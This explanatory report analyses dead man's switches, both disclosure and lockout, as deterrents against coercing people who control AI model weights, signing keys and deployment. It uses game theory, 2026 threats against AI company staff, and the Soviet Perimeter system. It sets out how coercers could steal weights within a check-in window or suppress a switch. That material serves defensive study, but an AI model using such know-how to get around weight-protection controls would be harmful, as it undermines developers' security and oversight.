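# Automatic disclosure and lockout switches as deterrents against coercing the people who control AI systems

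## Who controls an AI system, and how a check-in switch would protect them

A dead man's switch is a device that acts when a person stops doing something. In a train cab, the driver holds down a handle or pedal, and if the driver faints and lets go, the brakes come on. With a software version, a person has to log in or type a code by a deadline, and if they don't, a program sends a message, publishes a file or locks an account.

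People have also used the device as protection against violence. A gang or government that wants to force someone to hand over something valuable has less reason to seize that person if their silence would trigger a consequence the attackers badly want to avoid. Publishers of leaked documents have tried this. A newer question is whether it could also protect the people who control advanced AI systems. In this report, a *controller* is a person who can use, change, copy, release or stop an AI system, alone or with others. The *holder* of a switch is the person whose regular signal, the *check-in*, keeps it from firing. A *coercer* is anyone who uses force or threats to make a holder act or hand something over.

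### What there is to control

An AI model is stored as a large file of numbers called the *model weights*. Training adjusts these numbers until the model's answers are good. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. RAND, an American research organisation, calls the weights the "crown jewels" of an AI company and warns that a thief could abuse them almost without restraint. Many of a developer's safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests and bans on abusive accounts, run on the developer's own servers, so a stolen copy runs without them. A thief can also train away the model's built-in refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copy.

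Signing keys are a second thing worth controlling. A careful company sets up its machines to run only software that carries a valid digital signature, a short code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that any machine can check. Someone with that key could make the machines accept a tampered model as genuine. The third is deployment, the power to decide which model runs, for which users and under which restrictions. The last is the power to stop a system. A saboteur might force a controller to switch it off, while someone misusing the system might force a controller to leave it on.

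Companies have good reason to give each of these powers to only a few people, since each additional person could leak, lose or sell something. Even one person's access can be enough for a leak. *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone*, an essay on security at AI companies, describes how the French developer Mistral shared a full model with a few other companies, and an employee of one of them leaked it in January 2024. The model's 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, take up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Developers mostly keep weights in data centres, but some are still on researchers' own hardware, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

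A coercer can target people with authority or people with direct access. A chief executive can give orders but may not have any useful passwords, and the people who have to carry out the orders may start asking questions. An engineer can't give orders but might be able to copy the file immediately.

### Encryption, and why it moves the danger onto people

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can unscramble it. The key is a number, commonly 256 binary digits long. There are about 10^77 numbers of that length, far too many to try one by one, although computers routinely guess short passwords that people make up. In the simplest schemes, the same key locks and unlocks the file. Other schemes use a pair of keys, one that the owner keeps secret and one that anybody may see. Digital signatures use such a pair, with the secret key making the signature and the public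 key checking it.

Once the company encrypts the 140-gigabyte file, it is useless to a thief without the 32-byte key, and the key becomes as valuable as the file was. A person can memorise the key or carry it on a device on a keyring, but encryption does not protect that person from someone with a gun.

### Two kinds of switch

A *disclosure switch* publishes or sends information when check-ins stop. For example, a researcher at an AI company might fear that somebody will try to force her to copy a model. She writes down who has approached her and what they asked for, adds her evidence, and sends the encrypted file to three newspapers. They can't read it without the key, which she leaves with a *custodian*, a person or service that keeps a secret, or part of its key, for the switch's holder. Every Sunday she sends the custodian a code. If a Sunday passes without one, the custodian spends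 two days trying to reach her (the *grace period*) and, if it can't, sends the newspapers the key.

A check-in switch that releases an employee's written account of her coercer threatens someone who fears exposure. It does much less against a masked stranger, because she has nothing to write about him. If the coercer is a state that wants to be the only one with her company's model, she could instead set the switch to publish the model's weights. But then everyone else would have the model too, including people far worse than her employer, and her protection would put the public at risk.

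A *lockout switch* disables access or operation when check-ins stop. For example, a company's servers might accept new commands, such as an order to export the weights or lift a restriction, only with an approval that the controllers have signed within the past seven days. The servers hold the public key and check the signature and the date. On the eighth day without a fresh approval, they reject every new command until the controllers renew it, though the model may go on answering ordinary users. If someone kidnapped the controllers, their last approval would expire within a week unless they signed a new one. Unlike a publication, a lockout is reversible if there is a way to reset it. The reset is also a weak spot, because an attacker could threaten whoever can perform it.

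With a weekly check-in and a two-day grace period, a coercer who strikes just after a check-in has nine days before the switch triggers, and one who strikes at a random moment has five and a half on average. Copying 140 gigabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second office connection takes about twenty minutes. A weekly disclosure switch therefore can't prevent a quick theft and can only expose it afterwards. A lockout would need a much shorter check-in interval and grace period to interrupt one.

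Shorter check-in intervals cause more *false triggers*, in which a switch fires because the holder is ill or has lost a phone, though nobody has coerced anyone. If any given check-in has a 1 percent chance of failing for an innocent reason and staying unresolved through the grace period, the chance of at least one false trigger in a year of weekly check-ins is 1 − 0.99^52, or about 41 percent. With daily check-ins it is over 97 percent. The 1 percent is an illustration, and a careful holder might do far better, but more frequent check-ins raise the risk whatever the figure. A false trigger of the lockout disrupts the company for some hours, while a false trigger of the researcher's switch puts her file in the newspapers permanently.

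A coercer may also keep the switch from firing, which is *suppression*. The same failure can happen by accident. In 2003, near Waterfall, south of Sydney, a train driver died of a heart attack at the controls, and his slumped body held down the pedal that would have braked the train if released. The usual remedy is a device that periodically sounds a warning and brakes unless the driver releases the pedal and presses it again. This works when the driver has died, but a captor can force a living captive to respond. Some designs therefore add a *duress signal*, a covert sign such as a special PIN, which lets the holder report acting under threat while seeming to obey.

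### The threat in 2026

News reports about danger to AI companies' staff tend to lump together killing, spying, recruitment and coercion. Check-in switches are meant to deter coercion, and installing one to guard against the other threats can do harm.

The first threat is killing. At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and set an outside gate alight. Federal prosecutors allege that the man was Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, that he had travelled from Texas to kill Altman, and that he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and spoke of killing anyone inside (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). Police found him with kerosene and a document that called for the killing of AI chief executives and investors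 and listed names and addresses. California prosecutors added a charge of attempted murder (Associated Press, in OPB, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026). He has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

The U.S. Attorney said that his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an aim of changing public policy or coercing officials. That kind of coercion puts pressure on a whole society through fear. Nobody alleges that Moreno-Gama wanted Altman to hand over a key or give an order. The closest thing to a demand was in the document's closing letter, which advised Altman, if he lived, to take this as a sign to redeem himself.

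A switch that fires when Altman goes silent would not have deterred an attacker who wanted him dead. A lockout could even have encouraged someone willing to kill to halt AI, because the system stops accepting commands when its controllers die. That is a good reason to let the surviving controllers renew the approval.

There have been other threats of this sort. In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its offices after callers told the police that Sam Kirchner, a founder of the protest group Stop AI, had threatened to kill people there. Futurism's *Anti-AI Activist on the Run as Police Warn That He's Armed*, which retells reporting by *The Atlantic*, adds that members of the group did not consider him a danger to the public. In July 2026 The Wall Street Journal's *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* described several more threats, drawing on police records. Perhaps the closest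 in form to coercion came from an Oklahoma man who could not reach a human at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and wrote that he would come to the office with his pistol to discuss his refund. The same article reports that the security firm Liferaft counted a sevenfold rise in online threats against AI chiefs and data centres between late February and May, followed by a slight fall in June. Liferaft's business is scanning for such threats, so the figure deserves some caution.

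Companies have responded mainly by hiring bodyguards. Anthropic spent $2.75 million last year protecting its chief executive, Dario Amodei, more than four times his salary (Lin, 2026, *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year*). Few engineers can expect similar protection, though some may have access that is more useful to an attacker than his.

Spying works best when nobody notices it. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft for stealing thousands of pages about Google's AI technology for China's benefit, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. A case that autumn drew more attention. On 30 September OpenAI staff found a recording device, wrapped in toilet paper, in a USB port behind a television in an executive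 conference room. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at OpenAI. He is charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026). The charge carries up to five years in prison, and he has pleaded not guilty.

Public statements about Alfozan went further than that charge. The FBI's director spoke of an attempt to capture secrets about superintelligence, but prosecutors later told the court that they were not aware of any evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* reports that a judge released him on a $1 million bond and said there was "no spy story" at present. At the same hearing, a prosecutor said that investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer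 and 540 recordings on one of his devices, dozens of them allegedly of OpenAI meetings. These statements are hard to reconcile, and the trial, due to begin on 20 January 2027, may or may not resolve the conflict. OpenAI has said that it has no indication that he improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data. Nobody has accused him of threatening anyone. A check-in switch would not help in a case like this, because staff would keep checking in as usual while the recording went on.

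In the same court file, prosecutors wrote that a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly urged Alfozan over WhatsApp to join an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia, and that he agreed but wanted to wait until his OpenAI stock vested, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. By itself that is a job offer, but other approaches are less open. Georgia Wells, Erin Woo and Meghan Bobrowsky described OpenAI's staff training in an October 2026 *Wall Street Journal* article that Mint republished. In one training scenario, a stranger who is always at a San Francisco playground with a child makes small talk about an employee's work and turns out to be a spy. The company also warns staff about offers of money and seduction, and tells them not to wear its logo outside the office. Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings. A *New York Times* investigation,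 summarised in Italian in Key4biz's *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley sono un problema*, quoted a member of Google's security team who said that suspected seduction attempts had nearly doubled within a year, many of them aimed at the AI division.

A person who has accepted a bribe will keep checking in every Sunday. Randy Watt, a security consultant whom the three reporters interviewed, said that hostile actors may look for personal secrets they can use to blackmail employees. Blackmail is coercion, but the victim is still free to move around and can send every check-in on time, so the switch would not fire unless the victim chose to let it or used a duress signal.

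The closest case to physical coercion in the 2026 reports involves Palantir, a data-analysis company that helps Ukraine in its war with Russia. A grand jury has indicted a Russian, Igor D'iu, as a foreign agent and for interstate stalking. Prosecutors say he photographed employees' screens in a coffee shop and followed one woman's car for nearly 50 kilometres until she contacted the police (Reuters, *US Department of Justice charges Russian for targeting Palantir as foreign agent*, The Straits Times). He had ten handwritten addresses, at least five linked to employees' homes. The Insider's *Russian national arrested in California over surveillance of Palantir employees* adds that police found profiles of at least three employees, with relatives' names and notes on each person's strengths and weaknesses. Such files would help someone planning to threaten a family. But prosecutors do not allege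 that D'iu made any demand, and Palantir does not develop frontier models.

Fear of abduction has also reached China. Sources told the Swedish newspaper *Dagens industri*, according to the Norwegian paper Finansavisen, that the Chinese government urges Liang Wenfeng, founder of the AI company DeepSeek, to stay in the country because American authorities might arrest or kidnap him abroad. One source pointed to Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese technology company Huawei, whom Canadian police arrested in Vancouver in 2018 at American request. Joseph Cheng Yu-shek, a former professor in Hong Kong, told *Dagens industri* that he found it hard to judge whether the danger was real but was not surprised that Beijing believed it was. Liang turned down an invitation to a conference in Paris. DeepSeek has reportedly advised its staff against foreign travel, and some of them have reportedly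 lost their passports. The loss of passports is the only actual restriction on Liang or his staff in this account, and it came from the side that says it is protecting them. Arrests under a court warrant and government orders to AI companies are also different from kidnapping, though a person under arrest may not feel the difference.

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly known case of anyone kidnapping, torturing or otherwise physically forcing an AI controller to hand over weights or keys, or to operate a system. Cases may have gone unreported, though, because blackmail victims have strong reasons to keep quiet, as do companies about to sell shares to the public.

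No AI developer has publicly said that it uses a disclosure switch. This suggests that none uses one as a deterrent, since a switch can deter only coercers who know about it. A company might have a secret switch, but it would only publish the file after the harm was done. For now the case for such switches has to rest on game theory, on what happened to other people who held secrets or money, and on proposals by AI security researchers. A good argument from one of these sources does not make up for a gap in another.

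## When an automatic threat deters: the coercion game and the Soviet Perimeter system

A kidnapper who tells a holder to give up a key or get hurt is making a threat, and so is a holder who lets it be known that her files will come out if anyone takes her. Neither threat works unless the other side believes it. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), which Daniel Ellsberg first gave as a lecture on 10 March 1959, explains why such threats are hard to make believable. It describes a game in which the victim either resists or complies, and the threatener then either accepts the result or punishes the victim. Punishing usually leaves the threatener worse off too, and it comes too late to change the victim's decision to resist. A sensible threatener would therefore not punish, and a victim who expects this will resist.

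Ellsberg listed four ways to make such a threat plausible. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably to carrying it out. He can put up a forfeit that he loses if he backs down. He can leave the victim unsure what a rational person would do in the threatener's place. Or he can seem irrational or, like Hitler, actually be irrational.

A check-in switch commits its holder to a threat in advance. In this game the holder is the threatener, and the coercer "resists" by attacking her anyway. For example, the researcher left an encrypted file about the people pressing her to copy a model. If she had to decide whether to release it, two men holding her in a van could argue that publishing would only make them angrier, and she might well agree. With the switch, the newspapers get the key if she doesn't check in.

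The American economist Thomas Schelling built much of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) on this idea, and decades later he titled a retrospective piece on the book *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*. His best-known illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Schelling also described two climbers roped together on a mountain. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since both would die, but one can put pressure on the other by moving closer to the edge, where they might slip. A check-in switch that might fail resembles both examples, because the holder has given up her choice and the coercer faces a gamble.

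People can commit themselves to a threat without a machine. *Credible Commitments*, a lecture on Schelling's ideas, discusses the American troops stationed in Europe during the Cold War. A Soviet invasion would have had to kill tens of thousands of them, and the United States would then have had to fight even if it cared little for Europe. People would still have decided whether to fight, but the troops' presence left them little choice. A human custodian who has publicly promised to release a file is in a similar position, though with much less at stake.

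### The deterrence condition

Suppose a coercer is deciding whether to attack. Let V be his gain if he gets what he wants, and C the money, effort and risk the attack takes, however it turns out. Let D be his loss if the switch discloses its contents, and q the chance that the switch fires before he succeeds, in which case he gains nothing. q depends a good deal on how often the holder checks in.

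With probability 1 − q he gains V, with probability q he loses D, and he pays C either way. So he attacks if

(1 − q)V − qD − C > 0.

Collecting the terms that contain q gives V − C > q(V + D). As long as V + D is positive, deterrence therefore needs

q ≥ (V − C) / (V + D).

The units are arbitrary, since only the proportions matter. With V = 100, C = 10 and D = 150, the threshold is 90/250, or 0.36, so a switch that fires in time in four attacks out of ten would deter this coercer. For a lockout switch that exposes nothing, D is zero and the threshold rises to 90/100, or 0.9. If disclosure is worth 50 to the coercer, D is −50 and the threshold is 1.8, so even a switch that always fires in time will not deter him.

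| Situation | V | C | D | Smallest q that deters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure hurts the coercer | 100 | 10 | 150 | 0.36 |
| The same, with guards who make an attack costlier | 100 | 50 | 150 | 0.20 |
| The same as the first row, with a prize ten times as large | 1,000 | 10 | 150 | 0.86 |
| Lockout | 100 | 10 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Lockout, with guards | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Disclosure benefits the coercer | 100 | 10 | −50 | None |

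In the terms used by writers on deterrence, a disclosure switch threatens punishment, while a lockout threatens denial, meaning that it stops the attack from succeeding. A coercer who meets a lockout loses only the effort of trying, so the lockout has to work nearly every time. Lockouts may still meet this high threshold, because a server that rejects every stale approval may be more dependable than a newspaper asked to publish a file. Guards help either kind of switch, because they raise C.

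The row with the larger prize is the worrying one for AI. If a state thinks a model's weights are worth ten times as much as the first row assumes, the threshold rises from 0.36 to 0.86. Bringing it back down would take a D of 1,750, and the holder can't simply choose a larger D, because D depends on what she knows about the coercer and how much he minds other people knowing it.

The condition also assumes that the coercer loses the prize if the switch fires. A weekly disclosure switch might not fire until he has copied the weights, in which case he keeps V and risks only exposure. His expected gain is then V − qD − C, where q is now the probability that the file is ever released, and he stays away only if q is at least (V − C)/D. With the first row's numbers, that threshold is 0.6. If D is smaller than V − C, even certain exposure isn't enough to deter him.

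None of these numbers comes from a real coercer. Ellsberg eventually called successful blackmail an art, because the payoffs are whatever each side thinks they are. The formula is better for showing the direction of a change's effect than for judging whether a switch is safe.

### Coercers who want the switch to fire

The last row of the table generalizes. A coercer who gains more from disclosure than the attack costs him will attack even when the switch is certain to fire. With a gain of 50 and a cost of 10, his net gain is 40. If disclosure is worth more to him than V, a more reliable switch makes the attack more attractive.

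If the switch would publish a model's weights, some people might want it to go off. A government whose own developers are behind might be happy for everyone to have the model, and so might someone who believes on principle that weights should be public. Either could trigger the switch by making the holder miss a check-in, without extracting anything from her. The switch therefore gives people a reason to harm her that they didn't have before. The security writer Bruce Schneier made the same criticism of Edward Snowden's arrangement.

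A lockout can have the same effect on an attacker who wants an AI system halted, and it could have posed this danger in the attack on Sam Altman's home. Suppose halting the system is worth 100 to the attacker and an attack costs 10. Without a switch, he has to capture a controller and force her to shut the system down. If he thinks he has a one in twenty chance of succeeding, his expected gain is 5 − 10, a loss, so he doesn't attack. If a switch halts the system when the controller dies, he only has to kill her, and his expected gain is 100 − 10. In the formula, D equals −V, so q cancels out and he gets what he wants whether or not the switch fires. C would probably fall too, because killing someone is usually easier than kidnapping her and making her type a command.

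The obvious repair is to make silence lead to something the attacker doesn't want, but attackers want different things. A halt would thwart someone hoping to misuse the system but satisfy a saboteur. A saboteur gains nothing by killing a controller if the lockout freezes new commands, leaves the system running and lets the surviving controllers renew the approval. That lockout still suits a coercer who likes how the system is running and only wants to stop anyone from changing it. A designer has to judge which attacker is more likely, and the game can't be used to settle that.

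### Knowing, cancelling and bargaining

A coercer acts on his own estimate of q, which may be far from the real value. Suppose a switch would fire in 60 percent of attacks, well above the 0.36 needed in the first row. If the coercer thinks there is only an even chance that the switch exists, his estimate is 0.3. He calculates an expected gain of 15 and attacks, although his true expectation is a loss of 60. In most such attacks, the switch fires after the holder has been kidnapped, exposing the coercer and making the file public, which is about the worst result for everybody.

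There is some experimental evidence on what makes a threat believable, although it concerns nuclear war. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, asked British Members of Parliament and two samples of the public to imagine a Russian invasion of Estonia. Respondents read different Russian threats to NATO countries that might help Estonia. Some were vague, others explicitly mentioned nuclear weapons, and some of the explicit ones involved an automated launch system. Explicit threats were more credible than vague ones, and respondents were more willing to give in to them. Automation added something in each of the three studies, but inconsistently, and the researchers claim an advantage only in limited circumstances.

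The evidence therefore supports explicit threats more strongly than automated ones. Even the evidence for explicit threats is a stretch to apply to kidnappers, because it comes from politicians answering a survey. The experiments also found a drawback to automation. Compared with vague threats, automated threats made members of the public see Russia as more dangerous and want more military spending. A coercer who hears about a switch might similarly spend more on defeating it.

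He also has to believe that the switch won't fire if he leaves the holder alone. If it might expose him by accident anyway, he has less to lose by attacking. If f is the chance of a false trigger, staying away now carries an expected loss of fD, and the threshold becomes (V − C + fD)/(V + D). With f at 0.41, the illustrative yearly risk for weekly check-ins, the threshold in the first row rises from 0.36 to about 0.61. This estimate is rough because it treats the attack as settling the matter one way or the other, but unreliable switches deter worse and do more harm.

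*Deterrence games and the disruption of information* (Ma, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2024) reaches a related result. A retaliator has only a noisy signal of whether the other player has made a hidden threatening move, and the other player may be able to scramble the signal. More accurate signals make the retaliator less likely to strike and raise everyone's expected payoff. More scrambling can leave everyone worse off, including the player who does it. A missed check-in is also a noisy signal, and forcing the holder to check in scrambles it.

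Cancellation is harder to deal with. If the holder can call off the switch with a code, the coercer will demand the code, and q becomes the chance that she holds out under torture. To commit herself fully, she must have no way to cancel. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that even an automated launch system leaves people with some choice, since they have to design it and turn it on, and may be able to override it. An override would let the holder stop a false trigger, but it is also what a coercer would most like to get from her.

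She can try to reverse this by making it damaging, or impossible, for herself to give in. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on threats, describes a target who publicly announces that she'll never yield, so that yielding would destroy her credibility. It gives the American policy against paying ransoms as an example. A holder with no cancel code can say so publicly, and the coercer may then see no point in asking for one. But he may not believe her, and may coerce her anyway.

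Suppose he doesn't believe her, or has never heard of the switch, and it fires while he's holding her. What happens to her then? The economist Reinhard Selten's 1976 paper, *A simple game model of kidnapping*, helps answer this. Iqbal, Masson and Abbott set out his model step by step in *Kidnapping model* (2017). The letters here differ from theirs to avoid a clash with the ones above.

A kidnapper takes a hostage and demands a ransom M. The family offers m, which may be less. The kidnapper then either accepts the offer and frees the hostage, or kills the hostage and gets nothing. In either case, the police catch him with probability r. If they catch him after he frees the hostage, the family gets its money back and he suffers a penalty X. If he kills the hostage, he loses Y if he escapes and Z if he is caught, where Z is at least as large as X.

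Releasing the hostage is therefore worth (1 − r)m − rX to the kidnapper, and killing is worth −(1 − r)Y − rZ. Since m can't be negative, release is always better. A kidnapper who cared only about these payoffs would never kill the hostage, and a family that knew this would offer nothing. The kidnapper thus faces the same problem with threats that Ellsberg described. Selten avoided it by assuming that a kidnapper may kill for reasons other than gain, with probability a(1 − m/M), where a lies between 0 and 1. This probability is zero if the family pays the full demand M and rises to a if it offers nothing.

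Up to a certain demand, the family does best to pay in full, and the kidnapper does best to ask for exactly that much. It comes to aW/((1 + a)(1 − r)), where W is the family's loss if the hostage dies. He keeps the money with probability 1 − r, so he kidnaps only if

aW/(1 + a) > rX.

With a = 0.5 and W = 300, the left side is 100. If X is 400, kidnapping stops being worthwhile once the police catch more than a quarter of kidnappers. Like the condition for the switch, this one compares a gain with a penalty multiplied by its probability. If a is zero, the gain is also zero, because the kidnapper's power over the family comes entirely from the chance that he'll do something that doesn't benefit him.

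Selten assumed that the police were equally likely to catch the kidnapper whether or not he killed the hostage. Iqbal and colleagues let the chances differ, and found that release may stop being his best choice if the police are more likely to catch him after a release, which is plausible when the hostage has seen his face. Schelling noticed the same difficulty. A kidnapper might want to free his prisoner, and the prisoner would gladly promise not to inform on him, but neither can find a way to make the promise binding.

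Suppose the police catch 60 percent of kidnappers who release their hostage and 30 percent of those who kill. The penalty for being caught is 100 either way, and a killer who escapes loses 10. Killing then has an expected value of −37 for the kidnapper. Releasing the hostage for a ransom of 100, which he keeps only if he escapes, has an expected value of −20, so he does better to release. Without the ransom, the value of release falls to −60, and he does better to kill. A switch that destroys what a coercer wants while the holder is still his captive has the same effect as removing the ransom, so it can give him a reason to kill the holder.

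Handing over the key has the same effect, since he no longer needs her then either. She is safest while he still wants something that he can get only by letting her go, which favors a switch that fires in stages. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions that a threatener can show commitment by carrying out part of a threat. A disclosure switch could do this by publishing a tenth of the file after one missed check-in and the rest a few days later. A lockout works better here than a full disclosure because it can be reset afterwards. A colleague would have to reset it, and only after seeing her free, because the switch would be cancellable again if the captive could do it herself.

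### What armed Perimeter, and what it took to fire it

The best-documented attempt to build an automatic threat of this kind is Perimeter, or the Dead Hand, a Soviet system for launching nuclear missiles after the Soviet leaders were dead. David Hoffman, a Washington Post journalist who wrote a history of the late Cold War called *The Dead Hand*, explained its origin in an interview with Daily Kos (2009). In the late 1970s Soviet leaders began to fear "decapitation", a strike that would kill them before they could order a response. The Americans encouraged the fear. In 1980 President Carter signed a secret directive targeting the Soviet leadership, and officials leaked that part so that Moscow would know. The Kremlin also believed that the Pershing II missiles NATO was about to place in West Germany could reach Moscow in six to ten minutes.

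Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, made the system public in a New York Times article of 8 October 1993, *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*. He based the article on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed important details. He reconstructed how it worked from a test on 13 November 1984.

The General Staff, the highest Soviet military body, armed the system by sending a "fail deadly" message to a radio station near Moscow. The message contained part of the codes that unlock the missiles, so the station could act without further orders. Its instruments were set to detect nearby nuclear explosions and a break in communications with the General Staff. If they detected both, the station assembled a launch order and sent it by low-frequency radio to command rockets as far as 600 miles away. In a flight of about half an hour,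 these rockets would pass over the missile fields and transmit a signal that launched the nuclear missiles without any help from local crews. In the test, one command rocket flew from Kapustin Yar, and a missile in Kazakhstan received its signal and flew to the Kamchatka peninsula.

Hoffman's account involves more people. A Soviet leader who received warning of an attack could switch Perimeter on, passing the decision to three or four duty officers in a concrete sphere deep underground outside Moscow. The officers had a checklist to confirm that the switch was on, that all communication with the Kremlin and the commanders had stopped, and that there was seismic or other evidence of nuclear strikes. If all three conditions were met, they had the power to launch. Hoffman said that the Soviets had also planned a fully automatic version without the officers, but dropped it as too risky.

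An ordinary check-in switch triggers on silence alone, whereas Perimeter needed silence, explosions and an earlier decision by the leadership. Requiring several signs at once makes false triggers much rarer if the signs are independent. Suppose a holder's weekly check-in fails for innocent reasons 1 percent of the time, and her switch also requires her home alarm to go off, which happens falsely in 1 percent of weeks. The two would coincide by chance in one week out of 10,000, so the risk of a false trigger over a year would be about half a percent, compared with 41 percent for check-ins alone.

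Requiring both signs lowers q. If each sign appears independently in nine out of ten real attacks, both appear in only 81 percent. That is more than enough for the disclosure switch in the first row of the table, but not for the easy-to-attack lockout, which needs 90 percent. A careful coercer could also keep the switch from triggering by preventing just one of the signs.

The signs are less independent in a crisis, because the tension that would lead a Soviet leader to arm the system would also make broken communications more likely, and perhaps mistaken reports of explosions too. Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch could not be known, but was clearly higher in a crisis.

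The officers were the last safeguard, and Hoffman called them a human firewall. An incident in September 1983 gave a reason to want one. A Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a computer error and didn't pass it on. But officers don't always overrule their instruments. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI (2025)* discusses the Dead Hand alongside an incident in the 2003 Iraq war, when an automated American missile-defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system and chose to trust it.

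The officers might also have refused to launch in a real attack. By the time the checklist was complete, the leaders they had hoped to protect would have been dead, and a launch would have saved nobody. Ellsberg thought a threat was hardest to believe in that situation.

Nicholas Thompson, who wrote about Perimeter for Wired, saw the system as a restraint on Soviet leaders. Without it, he told NPR in an interview carried by KPBS (2009), a leader who saw what looked like missiles on a radar screen had about ten minutes to decide whether to retaliate, even though the signal might be a flock of geese. With it, he could wait, knowing that a response would follow even if he was killed. Thompson thought that on the whole it made the world safer. Similarly, a company that fears one of its controllers has been kidnapped might not need to shut everything down on the first rumour if a lockout will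 take effect anyway.

Perimeter would have been much weaker against a coercer who took prisoners. According to Thompson, it stood down if it could still reach the defence ministry, because that meant the leaders were alive. Captured leaders who still answered the telephone would therefore have kept it from firing. It also had to be switched on in time, so a surprise attack might have come while it was off. A holder who arms her switch only when she travels or feels threatened has fewer false triggers, but a coercer could likewise surprise her while it is off.

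### Where the accounts conflict

Blair wrote that a small team at the radio station carried out only "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. In Hoffman's account, the officers had real authority. The disagreement is odd because the two men shared a source, Colonel Valery Yarynich, who had worked on Perimeter in 1984. Hoffman's tribute to him in West Hawaii Today (2012) says that Yarynich cautiously gave Blair key details in the early 1990s, and that the system went on combat duty in 1985. The difference may be partly a matter of emphasis, since ticking off a checklist and then launching can look mechanical or momentous. In an essay published in 2014, Blair still described a system that "automated retaliation" and wrote that the Soviets, unlike American presidents, avoided giving launch authority to lower-ranking officers in advance.

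Soviet officials contradicted one another more sharply. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) reproduces records of interviews that the Pentagon contractor BDM held with many of them. Viktor Surikov, a missile specialist, told Hines in September 1993 that he and his staff had designed a "Dead Hand" trigger with seismic, light and radiation sensors, which would launch the command rockets if the leadership was dead or unable to communicate. Surikov said that his director and the party secretary for military industry approved the design, but that Marshal Akhromeev rejected it on General Korobushin's advice and it "was never realized". By Hines's account, Korobushin himself had told him some months earlier that the system existed.

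Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, compared interviews in which the officials gave conflicting accounts of automatic triggers. General Danilevich said that the Soviets had studied them but stopped because they were too dangerous and unreliable. Several others said that the military had deployed one, to be activated only in a crisis. According to the summary in Rijmenants (2010), *Dead Hand Revealed*, one of the officials interviewed, Vitalii Kataev, described sensors that could launch the command rockets by themselves once the leaders had unblocked a mechanism that normally prevented firing. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a paper on automation and nuclear weapons, notes that some former officials deny that the dead hand was ever operational.

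Much of this evidence fits together if the name Perimeter covered two things: command rockets that people could launch, and a trigger that would launch them from sensor readings alone. The rockets existed and the trigger was designed, but sources disagree about whether the trigger was ever put into service. That reading agrees with Hoffman, Surikov and Danilevich, but not with Kataev or with Blair's account. Most of the evidence is recollection, from people speaking years later about programmes that were still secret, and the question is probably not settled. There is more agreement about human control, since even those who describe an automatic trigger say that someone at the top had to arm it first.

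### A deterrent that nobody knew about

Whatever Perimeter's trigger was, the Soviet Union didn't tell the United States about the system. George Shultz, the American secretary of state when it came into service, wasn't told. When Thompson described it to James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, he replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that," according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*. The American estimate of Perimeter's q in the deterrence condition was therefore zero. The ordinary Soviet arsenal may well have deterred an American strike, but Perimeter can't have contributed much, and the absence of a strike isn't evidence that it worked. Yarynich told Hoffman that keeping it secret was "utter stupidity", because such a system deters only if the adversary knows about it.

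Thompson offered some reasons for the secrecy. The Soviet authorities were secretive by habit and didn't even tell their own arms negotiators. They may also have feared that the Americans would disable or trick a system they knew about. And if the system's real purpose was to calm Soviet leaders, the Americans had no need to know. Hoffman also suspected that the Soviets feared an attack on the system, but he admitted that he had no proof of the motive.

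A holder also reasonably fears sabotage. If she reveals where her custodians are, a coercer learns whom to threaten next. She can announce that a switch exists and what it will do without naming the people who will carry it out. But the coercer then has to take more on trust, so his estimate of q may drop.

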